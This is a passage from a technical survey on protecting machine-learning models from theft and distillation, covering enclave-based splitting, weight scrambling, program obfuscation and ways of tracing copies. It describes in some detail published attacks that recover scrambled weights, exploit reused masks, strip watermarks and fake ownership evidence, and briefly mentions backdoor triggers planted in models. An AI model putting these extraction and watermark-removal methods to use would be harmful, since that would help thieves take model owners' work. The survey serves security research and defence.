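Making a model resist fine-tuning does not by itself stop distillation. Retraining could also remove a model's resistance to distillation, since that resistance depends on the weights, and Zhan and colleagues did nothing to protect the weights from retraining.

An owner could in principle simulate the whole attack during training. The inner loop would retrain a copy of the teacher and then distil a student from it, and the outer loop would adjust the original weights so that the student performed poorly. None of the fifteen defences reviewed by Zloczower and colleagues does this. One obstacle is the compute required. On-policy distillation of a single Qwen student took 197 GPU-hours. Running 750 such simulations, the number in TAR's outer loop, would take about 148,000 GPU-hours for a teacher of only 8 billion parameters. Shorter simulations would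 take less compute, but an attacker could then train for longer than the owner had simulated.

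## Keeping part of the model out of the attacker's reach

A stolen weight file is of little use if the model can't run without something the file lacks. An owner can leave most of a model unprotected on a customer's device and keep a small but necessary part in protected hardware on the same device. If this works, whoever holds the device learns no more than someone who can only send inputs and read answers.

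### What an enclave isolates

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an area of a computer that the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's owner. Intel's SGX and Arm's TrustZone are two widely used designs. The model's owner sends the weights in encrypted form, and the enclave decrypts them, runs the model and releases only the answer. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) checked 24 popular Android apps that use machine learning in *No Privacy Left Outside* and found that all 24 showed the user only the top label, so even the probabilities could stay inside the enclave.

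Running a whole network inside an enclave is slow, because neural networks run fastest on graphics processors (GPUs) and most enclaves are part of the main processor. On a desktop computer, Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 classified 289 images per second on an unprotected GPU and 7.7 inside SGX. Enclaves on small devices also typically have only about 128 megabytes of memory, while a language model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. *LoRO* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models run entirely inside an enclave have 112 times the normal delay. Some recent Nvidia server GPUs have their own enclaves, which helps an owner who runs a model in a rented data centre but not one who ships it to phones.

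Designers therefore split the model. The enclave keeps a small part, and the GPU, which the attacker can inspect freely, does the heavy arithmetic.

### Splitting a model after training

Zhang and colleagues sorted the published ways of splitting a model into five types and attacked one example of each. Their attacker knows the model's architecture and downloads a public pretrained model that shares it. The attacker copies the exposed weights into the downloaded model, keeps the public weights wherever the enclave hides the real ones, and trains the result on a set of images labelled by the victim model that is less than 1 percent of the size of the original training data.

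The table gives the copy's accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. The last column compares each copy with one made when the enclave held the whole model, and averages the results over twelve combinations of model and dataset.

| What the enclave holds | Copy's accuracy, percent | Average, relative to whole model in enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.63 | 4.28 |
| The last layer | 70.11 | 3.92 |
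| The first four layers | 78.01 | 4.03 |
| The largest 1 percent of the weights | 74.84 | 3.91 |
| A random fifth of the layers | 79.28 | 3.76 |
| Non-linear steps only, with the other layers scrambled | 78.51 | 4.28 |
| The whole model | 15.41 | 1.00 |

None of the splits gave much protection. The victim models had started from public models, so the public weights were a fair substitute for the hidden ones, and a little training removed the remaining difference.

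Putting more layers into the enclave helps, but it sacrifices the speed that splitting was meant to preserve. The four adjustable schemes had to run between 82 and 95 percent of the computation inside the enclave, on average, to reduce the copy's accuracy to the level in the last row. The share needed varied so much between models and datasets that an owner could find it only by trial.

### TEESlice

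Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to training the model before splitting it. Training on private data changes every layer, so any part the owner then exposes contains some of what the model learned. Their method, TEESlice, splits the model first. It takes a public model as a fixed backbone, adds small private layers ("slices") that connect the backbone's layers, and trains only the slices on the private data. It then repeatedly deletes the least important slices and retrains, as long as accuracy stays within 1 percent of the original model's. The enclave holds the slices and the non-linear steps, while the GPU runs the backbone's linear layers, which are already public.

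The numbers that pass between the two would still reveal what the slices compute, so the enclave masks them. Let *h* be the features, converted to whole numbers, *g* a linear layer on the GPU, and *r* a random mask. The enclave sends *h* + *r* and gets the result back by subtraction:

$$g(h) = g(h + r) - g(r)$$

If *g* triples its input, *h* is 5, and *r* is 40, the GPU receives 45 and returns 135. The enclave then subtracts *g*(*r*), which is 120, to get *g*(*h*), which is 15. The real scheme takes the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so that the masked number reveals nothing about *h*.

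The copy of the ResNet-18 protected by TEESlice reached 10.90 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100. Averaged over the twelve combinations, copies were 1.23 times as accurate as when the enclave held the whole model. In a wider test with up to 30,000 queries, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between TEESlice and keeping the whole model in the enclave. With TEESlice, the enclave did about 5 percent of the computation, and the protected models handled 41 to 86 images per second, on average 18 times as many as with the whole model inside. The protected models mostly kept their accuracy, though the ResNet-18 fell from 79.94 to 76.79 percent on CIFAR-100.

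The copies' very low accuracy is largely due to the query limit, which allowed the attacker fewer than 500 CIFAR-100 images. The enclave does not enforce that limit. The protected ResNet-18 classifies about 47 images per second, so someone with the device could label 50,000 images in about 18 minutes and train a far better student on them. An enclave could cap the number of queries, but honest users who query heavily would reach the cap too. Language models answer more slowly, and *How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?* (2026) argues that on devices, where queries are limited, an attacker's success depends heavily on how they choose their questions.

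TEESlice also needs a public model to build on. It protects what a company added to that model, which suits an app maker who fine-tunes a free image network, but a laboratory that trained its own language model from scratch has no public backbone to expose. For fine-tuned language models, Zhang and colleagues suggested using the enclave to hold the small additions that LoRA trains. According to *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), this causes too much traffic between the enclave and the rest of the machine. AegisGuard shields only the additions that would help a thief most, which leaves some privately trained weights exposed.

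### Scrambling the weights with a key

An owner without a public backbone can expose all the weights in scrambled form and keep the key in the enclave. The simplest scrambling reorders a layer's units.

Suppose two hidden units compute 3 and 5, and the second layer multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 1, then adds the results to get a score of 11. If the owner swaps the two units and their second-layer weights, the score is 1 × 5 + 2 × 3, which is still 11. The model file looks different, but an attacker who copies it still gets a working model. If the owner swaps only the second-layer weights, the score becomes 1 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 13, which is wrong. An enclave that holds the secret order can correct this by swapping the 3 and the 5 before they reach the second layer, which brings the score back to 11.

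In general, let the first layer compute *f*(*xW*<sub>1</sub>), where *f* acts on each unit separately, and let the second multiply the result by *W*<sub>2</sub>. For any permutation matrix *P*, which reorders a list,

$$f(xW_1P)\,P^{\top}W_2 = f(xW_1)\,PP^{\top}W_2 = f(xW_1)\,W_2$$

A locked model contains *W*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sup>⊤</sup>*W*<sub>2</sub>, and the enclave supplies the missing *P*. Without this key, the model's answers are useless. In Safe Distillation Box, by contrast, the key restores only the soft labels.

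*TransLinkGuard* (2024) locks language models this way, using the enclave at every block of layers. An attacker can often work out the order of a layer's features, though not by guessing, since 4,096 features have 4,096! possible orders.

### DistilLock

*DistilLock* (Mohanty, Kang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to distillation. A customer wants to distil a company's language model into a small student model, using private data that must not leave the customer's device. The company does not want to hand over its model, so it delivers a scrambled version to act as the teacher. The customer trains the student on the teacher's logits, which are correct only when the enclave helps compute them. Otherwise the logits are random, and students trained on them got worse.

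The company uses two secret permutations. One shuffles the rows of the embedding table, which gives each token its starting features, so that the customer can't tell which row belongs to which token. The other, π, shuffles the features in every later layer. The enclave finds the right starting features *x* under a random mask, removes the mask, and passes *x*π to the GPU. In each block, the matrices that read the features are stored as π<sup>⊤</sup>*W* and those that write them as *W*π, so the shuffling cancels on the way in and returns on the way out:

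$$(x\pi)(\pi^{\top}W_{read}) = xW_{read}, \qquad u\,(W_{write}\,\pi) = (u\,W_{write})\,\pi$$

The features stay in the secret order through every layer, so the enclave has to act only once per pass, at the bottom of the model.

Mohanty and colleagues tested an attacker who copies the scrambled weights into a new model and trains it on 1,000 labelled examples. Over four models and eight tasks, the resulting model was on average 0.98 times as accurate as one trained from random weights, while a model trained from the unscrambled weights was 1.69 times as accurate. So training alone doesn't undo the scrambling. The enclave did 0.44 percent of the computation for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 1.11 percent for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion, compared with between 3.6 and 16.4 percent in three older schemes. The paper reports no measured running times. The share of computation can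 be a poor guide to these because moving data in and out of the enclave also takes time, which made up 36 percent of TEESlice's running time.

An attacker who reads the enclave's output can probably do much better. The permutation π never changes, and the Llama and Qwen models use a token's position only later, so the enclave sends the same list *x*π whenever a given token appears. An authorised customer could run each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary through the enclave once and record the lists. The scrambled teacher would then work with that table instead of the enclave, and the company's plan to delete the teacher after distillation would not help if the customer had copied the file.

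The attacker doesn't need the recording for some models. The public versions of all four models in the attack tests use the same matrix to convert tokens into features and to score tokens. DistilLock leaves the scoring matrix on the GPU with its tokens in the normal order and its features shuffled by π. According to the published equations, each token's column is then exactly the list *x*π that the enclave is supposed to guard. Mohanty and colleagues tested neither attack, though they warn that future adaptive attacks may weaken the scheme.

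### Recognising weights by their direction

Several attacks from 2025 and 2026 undo scrambling in models that began as public ones. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, treat each column of a weight matrix as an arrow. Fine-tuning turns the arrows only slightly, and scrambling reorders and rescales them without changing their direction. Suppose a public model has the columns (3, 4) and (4, −3), and an attacker finds the scrambled column (6.2, 7.8). Its cosine similarity is 0.9996 with the first and 0.03 with the second, so it must be a fine-tuned and rescaled version of the first. Matching every column this way reveals the secret order, and the attacker then needs only a small amount of labelled data to determine the lengths. Wang and colleagues used this attack, ArrowMatch, to break five schemes.

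They also proposed a remedy, ArrowCloak, which turns the arrows before reordering them. If **w**<sub>i</sub> is a column, the exposed version is

$$\bar{\mathbf{w}}_i = p_i\,\mathbf{w}_i + q_i\,\mathbf{v}$$

with secret numbers *p*<sub>i</sub> and *q*<sub>i</sub> for each column and one secret direction **v** for the whole matrix. Sharing **v** keeps the enclave's work cheap, because it has to multiply the input by only one extra vector.

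This sharing is also a weakness, because it makes **v** a strong pattern common to all the columns. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used singular value decomposition to find **v**, removed everything that points along it, and matched what remained to the public model. They recovered 99.92 to 100 percent of the secret order without querying the victim, and the rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94 to 99.5 percent of test inputs. With 512 secret directions instead of one, the attack still recovered 99.98 percent of the order in a BERT model, but the rebuilt model agreed with the original only 48 percent of the time. Using 512 directions also required the enclave to store and compute far more.

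Wang and colleagues argued that breaking their scheme, ArrowCloak, was as hard as solving learning with errors, a problem on which cryptographers base modern encryption. To establish this, they needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors. Liu and colleagues point out that they had only rewritten ArrowCloak to resemble that problem, which doesn't make it hard to break.

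Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, then showed that the weight scrambling in seven published schemes is a special case of one formula:

$$\widetilde{W} = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

*S* changes a few scattered entries, *L* adds a mask built from a few shared directions, *D* rescales the columns and Π reorders them. None of these completely hides the columns' directions. Many schemes change their keys regularly so that an attacker can't gather observations under one key. Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, exploits these changes by comparing versions of the same matrix under different keys to separate the mask from the weights. It then matches the columns to the public model and fine-tunes on at most 1 percent of the training data.

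The table shows the copies' accuracy in percent, averaged over ten combinations of model and task.

| Scheme | Training from the scrambled weights | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter (scattered entries) | 39.6 | 90.5 |
| LoRO (shared directions) | 41.1 | 90.6 |
| TSQP (rescaling) | 40.5 | 90.5 |
| TransLinkGuard (reordering) | 41.0 | 90.6 |
| ArrowCloak (directions, rescaling, reordering) | 41.0 | 90.3 |

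An attacker with the unprotected weights reached 91.1 percent, and one who fine-tuned the public model without the victim's weights reached 62.5 percent. The middle column shows that a simple attack can be misleading, because training from scrambled weights makes every scheme look better than hiding the model entirely. Mohanty and colleagues tried only this attack on DistilLock. Zhou and colleagues did not test DistilLock, but it reorders its exposed matrices in the same way as TransLinkGuard.

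Zhou and colleagues' defense mixes each column with another, and does the same to the rows, so that no exposed column is a copy of a single original one. Against Collapse, the copies performed only as well as the public model on average. They tested only the existing attack, not one adapted to the defense, and do not claim general security. Their prototype is also slow. One of BERT's twelve blocks took 903 milliseconds to process a text of 768 tokens. The GPU accounted for less than 5 milliseconds of that, and the rest was spent on scrambling, moving data and undoing the scrambling.

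### Masks used more than once

A company whose model has no public ancestor is safe from column matching, but not from an attack by Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*. It concerns the masks. To remove a mask *r*, the enclave needs *g*(*r*), and computing that for a fresh mask takes as much work as the layer the enclave wanted to hand over. Practical systems therefore prepare a small number *K* of masks in advance and combine them in random proportions:

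$$r = a_1 r_1 + \dots + a_K r_K, \qquad g(r) = a_1 g(r_1) + \dots + a_K g(r_K)$$

The combinations look random, but they all lie in a space of only *K* dimensions, while the features may have thousands. After enough observations, an attacker can identify that space, remove everything in it and read the secret order from what is left. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes, and report that the attack scales to models with 405 billion parameters.

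A mask that the enclave uses only once does not have this flaw. The owner could compute a large supply in advance, but each mask and its *g*(*r*) take up storage, and the supply runs out. TEESlice also relies on masks, so its security depends on its supply of fresh ones. Wang, Guan and colleagues write in *SLIM* that, across the field, schemes with security guarantees are slow because they call on the enclave so often, and the fast schemes are insecure.

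### Program obfuscation

In theory, an owner might not need special hardware to protect a model. Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still runs but nobody can understand how it works. The strongest version, virtual black-box obfuscation, requires that whatever an attacker can efficiently compute from the rewritten program, they could also efficiently compute by only sending it inputs and reading the outputs. A model protected this way could run on the attacker's own computer and reveal no more than an API without query limits.

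In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can scramble every program so that its code reveals no more than queries do. Their proof uses two programs. The first returns a secret number when given a certain long password, and zero otherwise. The second takes another program as input, runs it on the password and reports whether it returns the secret number. Someone who can only query the first program has almost no chance of guessing the password, so they can't distinguish it from a program that always returns zero. Someone who has its code, however scrambled, can tell the difference by running the second program on that code. Barak and colleagues also combined such a pair into a single program.

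Neural networks do not normally contain such traps, so the proof does not rule out an obfuscation method that works for them. But an owner can't rely on a universal obfuscator and would need an argument that the chosen method works for neural networks in particular.

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs *C*<sub>0</sub> and *C*<sub>1</sub> have the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody should be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart:

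$$C_0(x) = C_1(x)\ \text{for all}\ x \;\Rightarrow\; i\mathcal{O}(C_0) \approx i\mathcal{O}(C_1)$$

*Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020) gives a construction whose security rests on assumptions that cryptographers regard as plausible.

An obfuscator can meet this definition without hiding the weights. Two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units compute the same function, so the obfuscator must conceal which one the owner started with, but a thief could use either. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes a known obfuscator that meets the definition and is simple but impractically slow. It lists all circuits of the same size as the original that compute the same function and outputs the first in alphabetical order, which is an ordinary, readable circuit. An efficient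 obfuscator of this kind guarantees that its output reveals no more than any other program of about that size with the same behaviour. If any such program hides the network's weights, the obfuscated version does too, but nobody has shown that one exists.

Obfuscating the network is in any case too slow for now. Obfuscation constructions work on circuits of logic gates. A ResNet-18 performs roughly half a billion multiplications for one CIFAR image, and each takes hundreds of gates even at 8-bit precision, so the circuit would need well over a hundred billion gates. Published implementations have handled only toy programs, such as checking a short input against a secret pattern. Research on obfuscated networks is therefore theoretical. For example, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) assumes that an efficient obfuscator exists.

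Even with a perfect obfuscator, the attacker would still have a program that answers questions, and could train a copy on those answers (label-only distillation). The attacker could query the program as often as they liked without a provider noticing.

### Attacks on the hardware, and open releases

All of the results above, for and against, assume that the enclave does not leak. Real enclaves sometimes leak through side channels, which are physical traces of a computation such as its timing or its pattern of memory use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a series of side-channel attacks on SGX, including some that exploit work a processor does in advance, guessing that it will be needed. They say that owners can combine TEESlice with existing countermeasures, but they did not test any. Zhou and colleagues also exclude side-channel attacks.

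A thief who owns the device can also attack its hardware. The TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between processor and memory in recent Intel and AMD servers. From this traffic, the researchers extracted keys used to prove that an enclave is genuine. With such a key, a thief could pose as a genuine enclave and request the decrypted model from the owner's server. If every customer receives the same weights, one successful thief can share the decrypted model with everyone else.

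None of this helps the developer of an open-weight model, because the release has to include everything the model needs to run. A developer who held back a layer or a key would be offering something closer to an API that runs on the customer's machine.

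## Tracing copies that could not be prevented

An owner who cannot stop a thief from copying a model may still be able to prove where the copy came from. What the owner has to prove depends on whether the suspect model contains the stolen weights, was retrained from them, or is a student with its own weights. Identical files are easy to recognise, but a thief can reorder a model's hidden units without changing its answers, and a direct comparison of the files then finds no match. Retrained weights still resemble the originals, but a student's usually do not, so the evidence against a student has to come from its behaviour.

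### Comparing two sets of weights

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models started from separate random weights. If they did, the first hidden unit of one model has no reason to resemble the first unit of the other more than the second or the hundredth. The test finds the pairing of units with the highest total similarity and checks whether partners sit at the same positions. For a layer with *h* units, where *d*<sub>i</sub> is the difference in position between unit *i* and its partner, the rank correlation is

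$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

If two models have four units each, pairing them 1–1, 2–2, 3–3, 4–4 gives a correlation of 1, while pairing them 1–3, 2–1, 3–4, 4–2 gives 0. Real layers have thousands of units, so independent models almost never line up by chance. The test converts the correlation into a p-value, the probability that independent models would line up at least this well.

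The 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture formed 210 pairs, 69 of them related, and the test gave extremely small p-values for all 69. The related models included Llemma, which its developers made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. Shuffling the hidden units defeats this version of the test. A second version aligns the units before comparing them, and its p-values were close to zero for every related pair, even after the researchers retrained entire layers from scratch. These p-values are not exact, but for the 141 unrelated pairs they were distributed as exact p-values would be.

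The exact test does not raise a false alarm when two models share only training data. But it would count two models as related if honest companies had fine-tuned them from the same open model, so an owner also has to rule out a common ancestor. The tests need the weights of both models, and they classify a distilled student as independent of its teacher.

### Detecting a student

The test by Shi and colleagues looks for distillation. The verifier has the student's weights, can query the teacher only through its API, and has none of the training data. A generator therefore has to supply the inputs. The verifier trains it to produce images that the student classifies confidently, working backwards from the student much as DeepInversion does from a teacher. The verifier then shows *N* of these images to the student *g* and to each candidate teacher *f*, and calculates

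$$S(g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\mathrm{KL}(g(x_n) \,\|\, f(x_n)) + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. An image on which the two models diverge by 0.1 adds about 10 to the sum, and one on which they diverge by 0.5 adds about 2. The method names the candidate with the highest score as the teacher. An alternative score rotates one model's logits to fit the other's and measures how well they agree across all the images. For text-to-image models, the verifier uses an empty prompt and compares the resulting pictures.

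Shi and colleagues report relative improvements over the strongest baseline of 59.6 percent on CIFAR-10, 71.2 percent on ImageNet and 20.0 percent for text-to-image models. The absolute accuracies, in percent, matter more to someone facing an accusation. The middle columns average over different numbers of inputs.

| Task | Guessing | Strongest baseline | Shi and colleagues | With 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
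| CIFAR-10, four candidates | 25 | 52 | 83 | 89 |
| ImageNet, three candidates | 33 | 39 | 67 | 79 |
| Text-to-image, three candidates | 33 | 80 | 96 | 100 |

On ImageNet, even with 100 inputs, the method picked the wrong teacher for about one student in five. When a ResNet-18 had learned from a larger network, the method tended to pick the candidate teacher that was also a ResNet-18 instead, so it partly detects similar architecture.

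Every student in these tests had a teacher among the candidates. The method always names a teacher, so it would name one even for a model that had none. Shi and colleagues tried a yes-or-no version on text-to-image models, with ten true pairs and twenty false ones, but don't report a false-positive rate. Estimates from their reported accuracy and F1 score (which combines missed and false detections) suggest that, with 50 inputs, the test detected about 84 percent of the true pairs and wrongly flagged about 13 percent of the false ones. With 100 inputs, the estimates are about 90 and 25 percent.

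If one suspect in ten is a student of the owner's model, then at the 50-input rates only 42 percent of the suspects that the test flags would be students, and at the 100-input rates only 29 percent. False alarms may rise with more inputs because the test looks for any statistical dependence between two models' pictures, and unrelated models can respond to the same input in related ways.

A thief with labelled data can also make detection harder by giving the teacher's outputs less weight in the student's training loss, though the student then learns less from the teacher. In the image classification tests, students trained with standard distillation learned from the teacher's outputs alone, without true labels. When the teacher's outputs had less than half the weight in the loss, a student could be as far from its teacher as from an unrelated model.

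Shi and colleagues leave language models to future work. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) offers a test for copied language models that needs only API access. The verifier trains a stand-in for each of the two models being compared. Each stand-in is built from many specialised parts, called experts, and the verifier compares which experts the two stand-ins use for the same text.

### Marks that a student can inherit

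Owners can make tracing easier by planting a watermark before release. One method is to adjust some of the model's weights so that a secret calculation on them yields a known message. Checking for this watermark requires the suspect model's weights, and distillation removes it because the student model never receives the original weights. Another method is to make the model give unusual answers to secret trigger inputs. The owner can check for these answers through an API, and a student model may learn them during distillation.

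Copies do not reliably inherit a model's watermark. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026), watermarks that used trigger images unlike the training data disappeared from every copy trained on the model's top labels. The copier queried the model only with ordinary images, and the labels for those did not reveal how the model treated the trigger images.

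Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, therefore rehearse the theft while planting the mark. The two nested loops resemble those of TAR, but the simulated attacker distils the model, and the owner wants something to get through. In each round, a simulated student θ<sub>S</sub> takes one step towards the teacher θ<sub>T</sub>:

$$\theta_S' = \theta_S - \lambda\,\nabla_{\theta_S}\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)$$

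The owner then adjusts the teacher to lower

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(y_w,\ p_{S'}(x_w)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\ p_T(x)\big)$$

where *x*<sub>w</sub> is a trigger and *y*<sub>w</sub> its secret answer. The first term is low when the updated student gives the secret answer, and the second keeps the teacher accurate on ordinary images. For CIFAR-10, the triggers were 500 images stamped with a pattern that carries features of trucks, and the secret answer was "frog".

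The table shows how often copies gave the secret answer, in percent.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy trained on the teacher's probabilities | 99.9 | 95.4 |
| Copy trained on top labels only | 97.6 | 68.7 |
| Smaller student trained on probabilities and true labels | 73.9 | 80.7 |
| Unmarked model | 0.3 | 0.1 |

True labels weaken the mark, but their effect on CIFAR-10 varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 points over five runs. Pruning had little effect on the mark, which stayed above 90 percent until more than 70 percent of the weights were removed. The model's accuracy had already begun to fall sharply when 50 percent were removed.

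The 500 triggers share one pattern, so they are not 500 separate pieces of evidence. An unmarked model that happened to react to that pattern would give the secret answer to most of them. Even 68.7 percent, or about 343 of the 500 triggers, is therefore weaker proof than it looks, although an unmarked model would normally give the secret answer to fewer than one. The strength of the proof depends more on how many unrelated models the owner has tried, and Mei and colleagues ran five trials.

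Their removal tests do not include fine-tuning. Zhu, Liang and colleagues tested fine-tuning in *Reliable Model Watermarking*, using a different behavioural mark, which consists of correct answers to artificial images that most models get wrong. Between 87 and 97 percent of the mark survived pruning combined with fine-tuning, and 68 to 88 percent survived copying. Fine-tuning on deliberately altered images reduced it to 56 percent. The owner helps students inherit the mark by training the teacher to be easier to learn from, which works against any attempt to make the teacher undistillable.

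A hidden trigger may also pass to a copy when the defender does not know how the thief will train it. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, assumed they did not know the students' architecture or distillation method, and the trigger they planted in the teachers still passed to the students.

Embedding services can mark the numbers they return. EmbMarker, which Wenjun Peng and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a secret list of fairly common words and a secret vector *t*. The more of the words a text contains, the larger the weight *w* with which the service mixes *t* into the embedding *e*:

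$$e' = \frac{(1-w)\,e + w\,t}{\lVert (1-w)\,e + w\,t \rVert}$$

A student trained on these embeddings learns to produce embeddings closer to *t* for text containing the secret words, and the owner can test for that. Anudeex Shetty and colleagues showed in *WARDEN* (2024) that a thief can find and remove the mark before training, because it shifts all the marked embeddings in the same direction. Someone who steals the weights gets unmarked embeddings, since the service adds the mark after the model computes them.

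### A thief who knows there is a mark

Someone who holds the weights can try to erase a mark without knowing what it looks like. Xiao, Ye and colleagues observed in *Class-feature Watermark* (2025) that many marks rely on ordinary images stamped with a pattern and given a different label, so the model must draw a boundary between the plain image and the stamped one. Their attack resets the model's final layer, then fine-tunes the model on a mixture of correctly labelled images and heavily distorted images with random labels. This scrambles the boundaries where a mark might lie.

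On CIFAR-10, using 5 percent of the data, this attack cut the scores of four earlier marks from at least 96 percent to below 10 percent, with little loss of model accuracy. Two of the marks still scored several points above the level of unmarked models, so a faint trace remained. T2S also makes its triggers by stamping images and changing their labels, so the same attack might work on it.

Xiao and colleagues' own mark avoids such boundaries. The owner trains the model to give the same label to images of many unrelated things. After the attack, the original models still scored 95 to 97 percent on a measure of how strongly the answers cluster, and copies made through an API scored between 65 and 89 percent. Unmarked models scored 7 to 15 percent. (The paper's abstract gives a minimum of 70.15 percent for copies, but its results include one at 64.67.) However, they designed the attack for older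 marks. A thief who knew about this one could collect unrelated images and train the model to give them different labels.

A thief who offers the copy through an API can also refuse suspicious queries. In Zhu, Liang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, a filter for unusual images cut one older watermark from 100 to 17 percent but also lowered accuracy by seven points.

### Innocent resemblance and false claims

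Dataset inference tests whether a model was copied by looking for signs of the owner's training data. Models trained on similar data often behave alike, and *Holmes* (2025) notes that the test easily mistakes an independently trained model for a copy when its data has a similar distribution to the owner's.

Comparisons of weights can also mislead if the measure is poor. On January 1, 2026, the head of the Korean company Sionic AI alleged that Upstage had derived its language model Solar Open 100B from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the allegation rested on a 96.8 percent similarity between certain LayerNorm weights, which rescale a model's features. Upstage disclosed its full training record at a public session the next day, and the accuser apologised on January 3.

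Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* explains why the similarity score was weak evidence of copying. LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and close together in many language models, so their shared average dominates the cosine similarity. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.1, 1.0) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.987. Subtracting their average of 1 from every number changes the similarity to −1, because the lists differ from that average in opposite directions. A high score is evidence of copying only if unrelated models score much lower.

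Accusers can also fake evidence of copying. *SELF* (2025) describes an attack on HuRef, a method that identifies language models partly from how they process chosen inputs. The attacker raised the measured similarity of two unrelated models from 28 to 95 percent by searching for suitable inputs. *FIT-Print* (2025) shows that a dishonest developer can register a fingerprint designed to match other people's independent models, then claim ownership of any that appear later. A timestamp doesn't expose the fraud, since the fingerprint is older than the model it matches. A neutral examiner has a better chance of exposing it by testing the fingerprint on many unrelated models.

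### What an owner can do with the proof

*LiteGuard* (2026) recommends treating a fingerprint match as preliminary evidence, because a false accusation can damage the accused's finances and reputation. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more copies. In a lawsuit, a match could justify asking for the training records. Records of this kind settled the Upstage case within days.

Proof of origin is most useful for enforcing a licence against someone who retrained released weights, because the tests for that are the most reliable. With a distilled student, the owner also has to show that the licence or terms of service forbade distillation. An authority enforcing export rules would also need to know who passed the copy on, but a mark shows only which model it came from unless the owner gave each recipient a different mark. In the 2026 distillation campaigns, account records helped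 to link the copying to particular companies, but a thief who runs stolen weights privately creates no such records.

Tracing cannot stop anyone from using a copy. The owner first has to find the copy, and outsiders cannot test one that a thief uses only in-house. A court can order a company in its jurisdiction to withdraw a model, but it cannot recall weights that strangers have already downloaded.
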